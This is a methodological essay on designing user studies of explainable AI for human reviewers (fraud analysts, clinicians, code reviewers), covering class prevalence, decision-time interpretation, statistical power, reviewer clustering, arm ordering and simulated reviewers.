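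Participants also learn from practice how common positives are. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier project in which Wolfe's team tried several ways to reduce misses of rare targets. Only adding short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. Practice cases with feedback should therefore have the same proportion of positives as the main task, or they may change the threshold reviewers use in that task.

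In theory, payoffs could offset an artificial mix of cases, because the best threshold depends on the odds against a positive case multiplied by the cost of a false alarm relative to a miss. For the merchant, with 15% fraud, that product is about 1.5. On a balanced sample the odds are even, so participants would need to lose 1.5 times as much for a false alarm as for a miss. An ideal reviewer would then use the same threshold as at work, and the researcher could reweight the TPR and FPR.

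Real reviewers may not balance costs and prevalence as the formula requires. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards reduce the prevalence effect, which suggests that payoffs influence people, but not that they follow the formula. Professional analysts who have learned that missing a fraud is worse than raising a false alarm might also ignore a bonus scheme that weights these errors differently. A short pilot could check whether the scheme moves their threshold.

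### Choosing a mix

A natural mix is the simplest option when positives aren't too rare. The later fraud study had about 75 frauds per arm with this approach, but at 1% fraud the same number of orders would contain only five.

When positives are rare, an enriched sample is more practical, as long as the researcher discloses the mix and focuses on d' or the ROC curve. The TPR and FPR in such a sample will probably reflect a more lenient threshold than reviewers use at work. Long sessions can also cause problems, and *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* examines declines in detection during such studies.

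Placing known positives in routine work, as Evans and colleagues did, gives the most realistic error rates, but it is slow. To keep prevalence near 1%, they spread the 100 cases among roughly 7,000 routine mammograms (calculated from the published percentages). They collected 50 readings of cancers in nine months, compared with 300 in six laboratory sessions. Splitting the 50 routine readings across three arms would leave about 17 in each, too few to detect anything but a very large effect of explanations.

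The team also had to invent patient identities and keep the cases out of official records. The radiologists had agreed to take part but did not know which cases were tests. A merchant would need similar safeguards, or a senior analyst might phone a customer about an order from years ago.

When positives are very rare, a reasonable compromise is to compare the arms on an enriched sample and have the same reviewers judge a smaller set at the natural mix. The enriched sample shows whether the explanation improves discrimination. The smaller set has too few positives to measure misses well but plenty of negatives, so a lower FPR there than on the enriched sample would suggest that reviewers had become stricter about calling items positive.

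## What decision time shows

Decision time is the easiest outcome to collect because software can time every decision without knowing whether it was right. It is harder to interpret, because a lower average time with explanations may mean that reviewers found the relevant fact sooner, or that they checked less because the explanation sounded convincing.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) describes two analysts who check the same AI-written brief, which would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One compares the draft with the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst is almost six times as fast, but that brief goes out with both errors in it.

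### The speed-accuracy trade-off

People who stop looking sooner usually find less, so they can trade accuracy for speed. Lijo models this with a formula from a US Navy report of 1946 on the theory of search. Suppose a case contains an error, and a reviewer who looks steadily needs κ minutes on average to find it. The chance of finding it within V minutes is:

1 − e^(−V/κ)

If κ is 5 minutes, a reviewer who looks for 10 minutes finds 86% of errors. If an explanation points to the right place and halves κ, the reviewer can look for 5 minutes and still find 86%. If the explanation only persuades the reviewer to stop after 5 minutes, it saves the same amount of time, but κ doesn't change and the share falls to 63%.

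Checking less isn't always a mistake, however. It makes sense to keep looking only while another minute of checking saves more than a minute of trouble later. If q is the chance that a draft contains an error, c is what an unnoticed error costs later and R is what it takes to fix one now (both in minutes), the best checking time is:

V = κ × ln[q × (c − R) / κ]

With κ = 5, c = 600 and R = 10, the reviewer should check each draft for 12.3 minutes if 10% of drafts contain an error, and for 0.8 minutes if only 1% do. About 0.85% of drafts go out with an error in both cases, so a reviewer can spend less time checking a better model's drafts without letting more errors through.

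If the reviewer believes the error rate is 1% when it is really 10%, checking for 0.8 minutes saves about 12 minutes per draft but lets through 7.6 more errors per 100 drafts. At 600 minutes each, those errors add 46 minutes per draft, for a net loss of about 33 minutes. An explanation that made a model seem more reliable than it is could have this effect.

The model assumes that a draft has at most one important error and that reviewers never raise false alarms. Fraud analysts do raise them, and an analyst who keeps looking may find innocent oddities as well as real evidence, so more time doesn't necessarily reduce the false positive rate.

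Lijo tested the prediction about misplaced trust on a language model that checked other models' briefs. In one experiment, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true rate, the reviewing model let no wrong figures through. When the prompt gave the rate as 3%, the model looked up about seven fewer of the nine lines it could check than it did with the true rate, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The prompt also stated the price of a lookup and of an error, so the result is weak evidence about people.

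Lijo's method is more useful for user studies than his result. He logged every lookup and could see that the reviewing model corrected the figure whenever it looked at a line that exposed the error, so all the missed errors came from looking less. A fraud study could similarly log which parts of the screen an analyst opens. The log would show whether an analyst who missed a fraud had opened the panel with the telling fact and misjudged it, or had never opened that panel.

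### Escalations in the later fraud study

The average decision times in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* include the ten-minute penalty for each escalated order, which the appendix lists among the values used to calculate decision time. Multiplying an arm's escalation rate by 600 seconds gives the seconds the penalty adds to that arm's average. The rest is the time the three analysts spent.

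| Arm | Published average | Escalated | Share from the penalty | Analysts' own time | Average with a 30-minute penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 79.2 s | 5.9% | 35.4 s | 43.8 s | 150.0 s |
| Data plus score | 51.3 s | 2.2% | 13.2 s | 38.1 s | 77.7 s |
| Plus SHAP | 67.3 s | 3.2% | 19.2 s | 48.1 s | 105.7 s |
| Plus TreeInterpreter | 65.6 s | 2.8% | 16.8 s | 48.8 s | 99.2 s |
| Plus LIME | 57.7 s | 2.6% | 15.6 s | 42.1 s | 88.9 s |
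| Plus random features | 56.3 s | 1.2% | 7.2 s | 49.1 s | 70.7 s |
| Plus irrelevant features | 62.2 s | 1.6% | 9.6 s | 52.6 s | 81.4 s |

The score reduced the published average decision time by 27.9 seconds, but 22.2 of those seconds come from fewer escalations. Amarasinghe and colleagues call the drop in escalations "one significant factor" in the faster decisions, and by this calculation it accounts for four-fifths of the gain. The analysts' own time fell by only 5.7 seconds, or 13%, compared with 25% in the 2021 study, which had no escalation option.

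Fewer escalations still save money because they take up less of senior analysts' time. But the ten-minute penalty came from conversations with the analysts, not from a measurement, and the size of the gain depends heavily on it. The score saves 6 seconds per order with no penalty and 72 seconds with a 30-minute penalty. The team tried both of these penalties but reported only the PDR results, which don't depend on the penalty.

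With the score, analysts escalated fewer orders and were right on about 82% of the orders they decided themselves, compared with about 75% with the data only. These percentages leave out escalated orders because the team counted them all as correct. The higher accuracy suggests that the drop in escalations wasn't due to overconfidence.

The penalty also distorts the comparison between explanations and the score alone. In the published averages, analysts in every explanation arm were faster than with the data only and slower than with the score. Without the penalty, they were slower than with the score in all five explanation arms, and slower than with the data only in four. SHAP's published slowdown of 16 seconds against the score includes 6 seconds from escalations. Analysts escalated 16 of 500 orders with SHAP and 11 with the score, a difference that could easily be chance. The other 10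 seconds are the analysts' own time. The slowdown was less consistent in the 2021 study, where analysts were slightly faster with TreeInterpreter than with the score alone.

Removing the penalty also weakens the case for the team's suspicion that the analysts got better at ignoring explanations. In the published averages, analysts were 11 seconds slower with SHAP, the first explanation arm, than with random features, which came near the end. But the difference in escalations accounts for 12 seconds, so the analysts' own time was a second longer with random features.

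In interviews after the experiment, one analyst described reading the explanations carefully and double-checking them, which may partly explain the extra seconds. Another gave up on explanations that didn't make sense and found that this made reviewing much faster. Average decision time combines both effects. Amarasinghe and colleagues also suspect that some analysts verified the listed features more thoroughly than they would at work. If so, the study overstates the slowdown.

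### Sleep recordings, code and court cases

Three newer studies measured both time and performance, and their results differed. Two compared AI help with and without explanations, and the third compared AI help with explanations to no help.

In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), eight professionals marked arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings. An opaque version of the AI only suggested where arousals began, while a transparent version also showed its confidence over time, its decision threshold, the most likely starting point and the signals that had influenced it most. The professionals received this help either from the start or as a check after they had scored the recording themselves.

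When professionals used the assistance as a later check, transparent assistance improved detection of individual arousals by a median of about 30% over opaque assistance. But transparent assistance took longer than opaque assistance, and later checks took longer than assistance from the start. If the study had measured only time, transparent assistance would have looked worse. The slower, better scoring suggests that transparency made the professionals look more closely, though other features of the study could also have contributed.

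Each condition used a different patient's recording. By the published counts, the recording for the transparent check contained 209 arousals and the one for the opaque check contained 290, so the two tasks weren't equal. The team also judged performance against the clinic's labels, which were used to train the AI, so a scorer who accepted more of the AI's suggestions would tend to look better. The opaque condition separates the effect of transparency from the effect of AI help in general, but it can't show which of the transparent features mattered.

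In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) also gave all 34 participants an AI recommendation and varied only the explanation. About half the participants were professional developers. Each person decided whether to accept nine real changes to Python code: three with only the recommendation, three with added review comments, and three with the comments plus detailed explanations attached to particular lines.

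| | Recommendation only | Plus comments | Plus comments and detailed explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 66.7% | 89.2% | 77.5% |
| Average time | 164 s | 148 s | 166 s |
| Median time | 132 s | 124 s | 130 s |
| Longest review | 1,143 s | 419 s | 1,157 s |

The differences in decision time weren't statistically significant (p = 0.57). The AI's recommendation always matched the project's real decision, so agreeing with it was always correct. People with comments did significantly better than people with only the recommendation.

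Since they did so without taking longer, the comments seem to have helped them find the answer. But the comments averaged 320 words, which would take 80 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. Half of the reviews with comments took 124 seconds or less, including the time to type a reason for the decision, so many participants must have skimmed the comments or spent less time on the code than people without them. Skimming did them no harm here because the AI was never wrong, but the experiment can't show what would have happened if the AI had made mistakes.

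A flaw in the random assignment also made some pairings of code changes and explanations more common than others, although everyone reviewed one easy, one medium and one hard change with each type of help.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) found that AI assistance made reviewers both faster and more accurate. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant doesn't respond. Before granting one in a debt case, a court should check that the plaintiff's documents meet several legal requirements. Sixty-six law students checked seven requirements per case, in files that averaged about 55 pages. Half worked without AI, and the other half saw an AI recommendation on each requirement, with an explanation and links to the passages it relied on.

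With the assistant, students took 12.8 seconds (25.9%) less per requirement, and their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points. The time saved was statistically significant for five of the seven requirements, where it ranged from 24% to 34%. For the other two it was 7% and 18%. Four of the five largest savings were on requirements where students had to search several pages for a particular fact, which suggests that the links helped them find the evidence sooner.

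Students who used the assistant may have checked less even though they made fewer errors. The assistant by itself was right on about 93% of requirements, averaged over the seven types, and unaided students were right on about 88%. A student who accepted every recommendation without opening a file would therefore have been more accurate than the unaided group, and much faster. Students who used the assistant were right on about 94%, only slightly better than the assistant by itself.

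When the assistant was wrong, students using it caught most of its mistakes, but Worledge and colleagues report that those students tended to get fewer of these cases right than students without it. Both readings of the faster decisions therefore seem partly true. The experiment doesn't show whether the explanations or links contributed to the gains, because no group saw the recommendations alone.

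### Putting a price on the time saved

When help makes reviewers faster but less accurate, someone has to decide whether the trade is worthwhile. Lijo's preprint, the work of an independent researcher, adapts a ratio from health economics for this purpose and calls it the break-even defect cost:

break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per task / extra errors per task

Suppose an explanation saves 18 minutes per task but adds 3 errors per 100 tasks. It saves 18 / 0.03, or 600, minutes for each added error, so it is worthwhile only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later. An explanation that makes people slower but more accurate is worthwhile only if an error takes longer to deal with than to prevent. One that makes people both faster and more accurate is worthwhile however long errors take to deal with.

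Lijo applies the ratio to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants with GPT-4 and some training in how to use it took 26.2 minutes, compared with 37.7 for those without AI, but were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often. Dividing the 11.5 minutes saved by 0.245 gives 47 minutes, so GPT-4 saves time overall only if a wrong answer takes less than that to fix, on average. Redoing the task without AI would take 38 minutes, which leaves 9 minutes for finding the error and undoing its effects.

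The score in the 2021 fraud study has a much lower break-even point. It saved 14.9 seconds per order and added 4.9 errors per 100 orders when the error rates are reweighted to 15% fraud. It therefore breaks even at about 5 minutes per error, half the time that Amarasinghe and colleagues allow for one escalation. With their costs for missed frauds and blocked customers, and orders of $100 each, the additional errors would cost the merchant about $7.50 per order. An analyst's time would have to be worth about $1,800 an hour for the 15 seconds saved to offset that loss.

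The loss of accuracy in that calculation is only about one standard error, so it may not be real. This is a general problem with the ratio. If the number of extra errors is close to zero, the break-even cost becomes enormous, and a small change in the data can reverse its meaning. It is safer to choose several plausible costs and report the net saving for each, with a confidence interval:

net saving per task = minutes saved − (extra errors per task × cost of an error in minutes)

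The ratio also counts all errors equally. In the later fraud study, analysts with LIME took 6.4 seconds longer per order than with the score alone and made one fewer error per 100 orders, so the break-even point is about 11 minutes of analyst time per error avoided. But they missed more frauds and blocked fewer honest customers, and the merchant lost more revenue. The ratio could still make LIME look worthwhile to a merchant whose average error costs more than 11 minutes of analyst time. When the arms differ in the kinds of errors people make, the researcher should price each kind separately.

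### Averages of skewed times

Decision times are usually skewed because a review can't take less than zero seconds but can take a very long time. One review in the code study lasted 1,157 seconds. If it had taken the median time, the average for its condition would have been 156 seconds, not 166. People were slowest with the detailed explanations when measured by average time, but slowest with only the recommendation when measured by median time.

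The median isn't always the better measure, because it can rise while the total time falls. Suppose an analyst reviews nine easy orders and one hard one. An explanation lengthens each easy review from 30 seconds to 33 and shortens the hard one from 600 seconds to 480. The median rises by 10%, but the total falls from 870 seconds to 777. A manager deciding how many analysts to employ needs the average, because multiplying it by the number of orders gives the total time. The median is more useful to an analyst who wants to know how long a typical order will take.

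Many researchers analyse the logarithms of the times, as Kraft and colleagues did. This reduces the influence of very long reviews and allows effects to be expressed as percentages. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives the geometric mean, which rises by 6.6% in the example. This too would suggest that the explanation slows the analyst down.

The choice also matters in real data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced developers complete 246 programming tasks, some with AI tools and some without. METR analysed the logarithms of the times and found that tasks took 19% longer with AI. Lijo used the ratio of the average times on the same data and got 24%. The figures differ mainly because times with AI were more spread out, which raises the arithmetic mean more than the geometric mean. Both are correct, but readers can't tell which was used if a report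 gives only a percentage slowdown.

For fraud review, the average seems a better main measure than the median, because long reviews and escalations use up working hours. The median would hide almost all the time spent on escalations, since they affect only a few orders in each arm. A test on the logarithms of the times can also be useful when a few long reviews dominate the average. Researchers should choose the main analysis before they see the data, so that they can't pick whichever one favours their explanation.

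### Interruptions, time limits and practice

Recorded decision time can include interruptions, such as phone calls. Researchers can record when the review window is inactive and subtract those periods, or let reviewers pause the timer. Either method is better than deleting every long review, which would also remove the hardest cases, where an explanation might save the most time. If neither is possible, researchers can set a maximum review time in advance and report how many reviews in each arm exceeded it.

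Very short reviews need attention too. In a five-person pilot, Gao and colleagues found that some participants finished so quickly that they probably hadn't reviewed the code properly. The team then required a written reason for every decision. This requirement may have discouraged careless reviews, but it didn't prevent them, since the shortest reviews in the main study took 11 to 13 seconds. The requirement also added typing time to every measurement.

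A time limit can hide how slow reviewers are or turn their slowness into errors. Worledge and colleagues stopped each case after ten minutes and marked unfinished requirements as satisfied. Someone who needed 15 minutes would therefore appear to have taken 10, so the limit may have understated the time the assistant saved. Most requirements were satisfied, so the automatic answers were usually right, but any wrong ones counted as missed defects.

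Because the later fraud study ran its arms in a fixed order, practice could account for the 5.7 seconds of their own time that the analysts saved with the score. Practice can't account for the slower reviews with explanations, although fatigue could. The analysts also received no feedback during the study, as they would at work, and one expected to get faster after learning to trust the explanations. Times from the first few hundred orders may therefore overstate how much explanations slow analysts in the long term.

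The three fraud analysts differed noticeably in speed. Comparing each analyst's times across arms removes these differences. Amarasinghe and colleagues also fitted a regression that adjusted for the analyst and the order's value. It gave the same 27.9-second saving for the score, but its times included the escalation penalty, so it can't show how much faster the analysts themselves became.

### Separate times for positive and negative cases

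With a skewed class mix, the overall average mostly reflects the time people spend on negative cases. If p is the share of positive cases:

average time = p × average time on positives + (1 − p) × average time on negatives

Suppose an explanation makes analysts spend 20 seconds longer on each fraudulent order, because it shows them something worth investigating, and 5 seconds less on each legitimate one. Average decision time falls by 1.25 seconds in a sample with 15% fraud but rises by 7.5 seconds in a sample with 50% fraud. The results differ only because the mix of orders differs, since the explanation has the same effect on each kind of order in both samples.

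The skew was stronger in the court experiment. Of the 1,428 requirements that the students in each group checked, only 89, or about 6%, had a defect, and two of the seven types had none. Almost all of the 25.9% time saving therefore came from requirements that were satisfied. If the assistant had made students 20% slower on the defective ones, the overall saving would barely have changed.

Neither fraud study published separate times for frauds and legitimate orders, although both teams had the labels to calculate them. Splitting the times further by whether the analyst was right would also be useful. If analysts with an explanation decide fastest on the frauds they miss, the explanation is probably making them stop too soon. If they spend as long on the missed frauds as on the ones they catch, they probably looked at the evidence and misjudged it, and a longer review wouldn't help.

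## How many cases and reviewers a study needs

What a study can show about misses depends on how many positive cases it contains, not on how many cases in total. In the later fraud study, each arm had 500 orders but only about 75 frauds. For a rate p estimated from k independent cases, an approximate 95% confidence interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / k]

Analysts with the score caught 49.3% of the frauds, with an interval of about ±11 points (38% to 61%). Their false positive rate of 12% comes from about 425 legitimate orders, so its interval is only about ±3 points.

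A difference between two arms is even less certain, because chance affects both rates. The TPR was 38.4% with SHAP's explanations, 10.9 points lower than with the score alone. The 95% interval for this change runs from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 5. A fall of 27 points would mean four more missed frauds in every 100 orders and add about 3.5 points to PDR if all orders had equal value. Amarasinghe and colleagues correctly reported no significant difference, but their data are compatible with both no effect and a serious one.

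Combining the three explanation arms helps only a little. In the counts from *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023), analysts in these arms declined or escalated 86 of 223 frauds, or 39%. The interval for the change from the score arm still runs from a fall of 24 points to a rise of 2, because the score arm has only 75 frauds.

A study that compares several explanations with one score-only arm should therefore give that arm more cases than each of the others. With three explanations, the most efficient split gives it √3, or about 1.7, times as many cases as each explanation arm. The 2021 study instead gave the score arm 200 orders and each explanation arm 300. The most efficient split of the same 1,100 orders would have made the intervals for comparing each explanation arm with the score arm about 10% narrower.

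The counts also help explain the inconsistency in the published LIME results. Analysts declined or escalated 28 of 74 frauds, which supports the printed TPR of 38.7%. They blocked 39 of 426 legitimate orders, which gives an FPR of about 9% instead of the printed 8%, so the misprint is probably in the FPR.

### Planning the number of positives

Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in TPR from 50% to 40%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The formula from the 2021 study works here with different constants:

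n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² = 385 positives per arm

Prevalence then determines how many cases reviewers have to read. The last column assumes 45 seconds per case, which is close to how long the analysts took in the later fraud study.

| Prevalence | Cases per arm | Hours of review per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 770 | 10 |
| 15% | 2,570 | 32 |
| 1% | 38,500 | 481 |

With 75 frauds per arm, the later study had about a 24% chance of detecting such a fall at the 5% level, and about 34% at its own 10% threshold. At that threshold, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of about 20 points.

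Smaller effects need far more cases. Detecting a fall of 5 points instead of 10 takes about 1,560 positives per arm. Showing that an explanation does no harm also takes many cases. If the explanation has no effect, a study needs about 1,240 positives per arm to rule out a fall of more than 5 points from a TPR of 50%, with the same power and a 5% one-sided test.

A researcher who wants to describe one arm accurately can start from the width of the interval instead. *Training of Field-Workers for Rapid Assessment of Scabies Prevalence* uses Buderer's method, which calculates the number of positives needed and divides it by the prevalence. At 25% prevalence, the study needed at least 192 people, of whom about 48 would have scabies. At 2.5%, it would have needed 1,920 people to include the same number with scabies.

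If reviewers miss no positives in a study, their true miss rate may still be above zero. If that rate is m, the chance of no misses in k independent positives is (1 − m)ᵏ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit for m of about 3/k. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30.

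An analyst who catches all of 75 frauds could still have a true miss rate of up to 4%. If 1% of orders are fraudulent, a sample of 500 will contain about five frauds, and an analyst who catches all five could still have a miss rate of up to 45% (by the exact formula, which is needed for a sample this small). To show that the miss rate is below 1%, a study needs about 300 positives with no misses.

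### Decisions that aren't independent

These calculations are too optimistic because they treat every decision as independent. An analyst who is reluctant to flag one order will probably be reluctant to flag the next. A clever fraud may fool everyone who sees it, so three analysts' decisions on one fraud provide less information than three decisions on different frauds.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures the first problem. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between reviewers. If each reviewer decides n cases, the variance of an arm's average grows by a factor called the design effect:

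design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

*Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* shows that a correlation (ρ) of 0.01 within groups increases the standard error by 4% when each group contributes 10 observations, but more than triples it when each contributes 1,000.

Suppose each fraud analyst reviews 25 of an arm's 75 frauds, and analysts' true TPRs have a standard deviation of 11 points. Then ρ is about 0.05 and the design effect is 2.2. The TPR's interval widens from ±11 points to about ±17 when the TPR is used as an estimate for fraud analysts in general. With only three analysts, the interval couldn't be narrower than about ±12.5, even with unlimited frauds. Variation between analysts affects comparisons between arms less if every analyst works in every arm, because a strict analyst is strict in all of them.

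One solution is to use many reviewers and give each only a few cases. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) planned for 250 clinicians, who each decided four cases, three with AI advice. The power calculation allowed for a ρ between 0.1 and 0.4. By the design-effect formula, 1,000 such decisions are equivalent to between 455 and 770 independent ones. *How Many Participants?* also recommends spreading a fixed number of trials over more people in reaction-time studies, but a merchant with three analysts can't do that.

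The cases in a study are a sample, just as the reviewers are. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* makes this argument about the stimuli in brain-imaging experiments. Few researchers would trust a comparison of two conditions with five different people in each, but many compare conditions with only five different pictures in each.

The fraud study may have had this problem even with 500 orders per arm. Martin and colleagues calculated the fraud model's own PDR on each arm's orders, and it was 10.2% for TreeInterpreter, 10.9% for SHAP and 16.4% for LIME. The model was the same in every arm, so the orders must account for the difference. The analysts' poor PDR with LIME may therefore have come partly from an unlucky draw of expensive or difficult orders. The intervals for the model's PDR overlap, so this isn't certain, but showing the same orders in every arm would have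 removed the doubt.

### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model accounts for both reviewers and cases. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an analyst catches a fraud, it might look like this:

log-odds of catching the fraud = baseline + effect of the arm + reviewer's general tendency + reviewer's own response to the arm + difficulty of the case

The researcher wants to estimate the effect of the arm. The model treats the last three terms as random draws and estimates how much each varies. If explanations help some reviewers and hinder others, that variation widens the interval for the average effect.

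No simple formula gives the sample size for such a model, so researchers often use simulation. They generate data with an assumed effect and variation, fit the model, repeat this many times and count how often the model detects the effect. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) used simulation to choose a sample of 340 participants, 85 in each of four conditions, which gave 82% power to detect a small interaction.

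In one study, the researchers had to recruit 551 people because they excluded 209. By the published counts, 143 of those excluded were in the condition without AI support and only 9 were in the one with interactive explanations. When exclusions are this uneven, planning for them isn't enough, because the people left in each condition may no longer be comparable. Researchers should report results for everyone as well as for those who passed the checks.

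### Reader studies and the limits of three analysts

Radiologists' standard design for this problem is the multi-reader, multi-case study. According to *G4 & the balanced metric family*, the US Food and Drug Administration often recommends it for validating new technology. In its most common form, every reader judges every case in every condition. The researcher calculates an outcome, usually the AUC, for each reader and tests whether the average difference between conditions is large compared with the variation across readers and cases.

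In *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, Hillis and Schartz (2018) plan such a study from earlier data on five radiologists who looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of scan. They want 80% power to detect a difference of 0.05 in AUC. The last column is calculated from their results.

| Radiologists | Cases needed | Total readings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | more than 2,000 | more than 12,000 |
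| 5 | 213 | more than 2,100 |
| 6 | 170 | about 2,000 |
| 8 | 134 | about 2,100 |

Cutting the number of readers from eight to five hardly changes the total work, but cutting it from five to three increases the work more than fivefold. Three readers provide too little information about how much readers differ, and adding cases can hardly make up for that.

Hillis and Schartz therefore recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for conclusions about readers in general. With fewer, they advise treating the readers as fixed and drawing conclusions only about those people. Treating five radiologists as fixed, for example, reduces the number of cases needed from 213 to 126, because the analysis ignores the variation between readers.

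A study with three fraud analysts can support a conclusion about how those three would handle other orders from the same merchant. That may be enough for the merchant. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that their participants were the partner organisation's entire staff of fraud analysts. But results from three people can't show whether explanations would help analysts elsewhere, or whether less experienced analysts would benefit more. Adjusting for the analyst in a regression, as the team did, doesn't remove this limit.

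The choice of reviewers matters as well as the number. Three of the six ophthalmologists in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* co-wrote the paper. These three knew what the explanations were supposed to achieve, which could have influenced how they used them.

### When the order of the arms is fixed

Both fraud teams ran the arms in a fixed order with the explanations last, so the measured effect of an explanation includes any effect of practice or fatigue. Jesus and colleagues chose this order so that analysts could get used to each new element before the next one appeared. A larger sample would make the estimate of the combined effect more precise, but it would not separate the effect of the explanation from that of practice or fatigue.

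Even three analysts could have taken the arms in different orders:

| Analyst | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Data only | Score | Explanation |
| B | Score | Explanation | Data only |
| C | Explanation | Data only | Score |

Suppose practice makes everyone 5 seconds faster in the second block and 8 seconds faster in the third. Each arm then gets the same average benefit, 4.3 seconds, and practice cancels out of the comparison. It won't cancel completely if analysts learn at different rates. Once the explanations are gone, Analyst C may also keep checking the facts they highlighted, which would make the data-only arm look better. Jesus and colleagues' order avoids this second problem but doesn't cancel out practice.

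With more reviewers, a crossover study can use the same cases in both conditions. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged all the cases twice, at least four weeks apart so that they had time to forget them. They had AI help with one half of the cases in the first session and with the other half in the second. *Temporal subtraction CT with nonrigid image registration improves detection of bone metastases* instead randomly assigned nine readers to start without the subtraction images and nine to start with them, with more than 30 days between sessions.

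A gap between sessions isn't enough if every reader meets the conditions in the same order. In *From routine full-spine radiographs to decision-oriented Risser stratification*, every reader worked unaided first and then, at least a week later, with the AI's answer and a heatmap. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, all three radiologists saw AI marks in the first session and none in the second. Practice would make AI-aided reading look better in the first study and unaided reading look better in the second. Both studies shuffled the cases, but that doesn't correct this bias.

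### One primary outcome

The more outcomes a study tests, the more likely it is to find a significant difference by chance. If a researcher runs ten independent tests at the 10% threshold and no real differences exist, the probability of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The later fraud study had seven arms and nine measures in its main results. Comparing every pair of arms on every measure would take 189 tests, and about 19 would be significant by chance if no real differences existed. Amarasinghe and colleagues reduced the problem by testing specific hypotheses instead, but in describing the tests they mention no correction for the number of comparisons.

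The best protection is to name one primary outcome and one main comparison before collecting data. For a merchant, that might be the difference in PDR between reviews done with the explanation and reviews done with the score alone. The primary outcome should be the one people will use to decide whether to adopt the explanation, and the study has to be large enough to measure it. A sample large enough to measure decision time can be much too small to measure misses.

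Researchers can correct the remaining tests with the Bonferroni method, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) had three hypotheses, so it lowered its threshold from 0.05 to 0.017 and used the lower threshold to calculate its sample size of 230 people. In the TPR example, the same correction would raise the number of positives needed per arm from 385 to about 513.

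The Holm–Bonferroni method, which Jesus and colleagues used, is less strict than Bonferroni but still limits the overall risk of a false alarm. It compares the smallest p-value with the threshold divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with the threshold divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping when a p-value is above its limit. With p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 and a threshold of 0.05, only the first result is significant under Bonferroni, but all three are under Holm–Bonferroni.

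Every comparison, significant or not, should come with a confidence interval. Amarasinghe and colleagues report that their study had almost 70% power for the slowdown they observed with explanations, but an interval would be more useful. Their regression estimated that SHAP added 15.9 seconds per order, including the escalation penalty (p = 0.02), which implies a 95% interval of roughly 2.5 to 29 seconds. The merchant can see from the interval that the slowdown might be trivial or might be half a minute per order. Hillis and Schartz also recommend reporting the interval, and cite statisticians who say that power calculations add nothing once it is known.

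### Simulated reviewers

Reviewers are scarce, so researchers would like to rule out weak explanations before asking anyone to test them. Martin and colleagues tried this with machine-learning models in place of the fraud analysts. For each explanation method, they trained a random forest on 1,000 orders, using each order's data, fraud score and explanation. They then had it classify the 500 orders the analysts had seen. They trained another random forest without explanations.

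| Arm | Simulated PDR (90% interval) | Analysts' PDR (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 9.7% (4.7–12.7) | 9.2% (6.8–11.2) |
| Plus SHAP | 8.1% (5.2–10.5) | 9.7% (7.8–11.6) |
| Plus TreeInterpreter | 7.1% (5.4–8.7) | 10.0% (8.1–11.9) |
| Plus LIME | 10.3% (6.1–13.1) | 11.6% (8.7–14.5) |

Neither the simulation nor the analysts showed a significant benefit from explanations, and Martin and colleagues take this as initial evidence for simulating first. This evidence is weak because two imprecise experiments will often both give null results, and Martin and colleagues mention the limited statistical power. The simulated reviewers also predicted the analysts' individual decisions no better than the fraud model's score did.

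A simulated reviewer of this kind tests whether an explanation contains information that a model can use. It doesn't get tired, overlook parts of the screen or trust an explanation because it sounds convincing, and its speed doesn't predict an analyst's.

When Martin and colleagues removed the order's data and left only the score and explanation, PDR rose from 7.1% to just 7.2% with TreeInterpreter, but from 10.3% to 15.2% with LIME. This suggests testing a shorter screen that shows only the score and the TreeInterpreter explanation. Such a screen might save analysts time, but only a study with analysts could confirm that.

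Language models can imitate people more directly, but recent comparisons suggest caution. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks, in which a user asks an AI agent for help. The simulated users were more cooperative, objected less when something went wrong and often gave more favourable ratings. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for similar tasks, also concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people. Neither study tested case review, but a simulated analyst that rarely objects would be a poor test of over-reliance.

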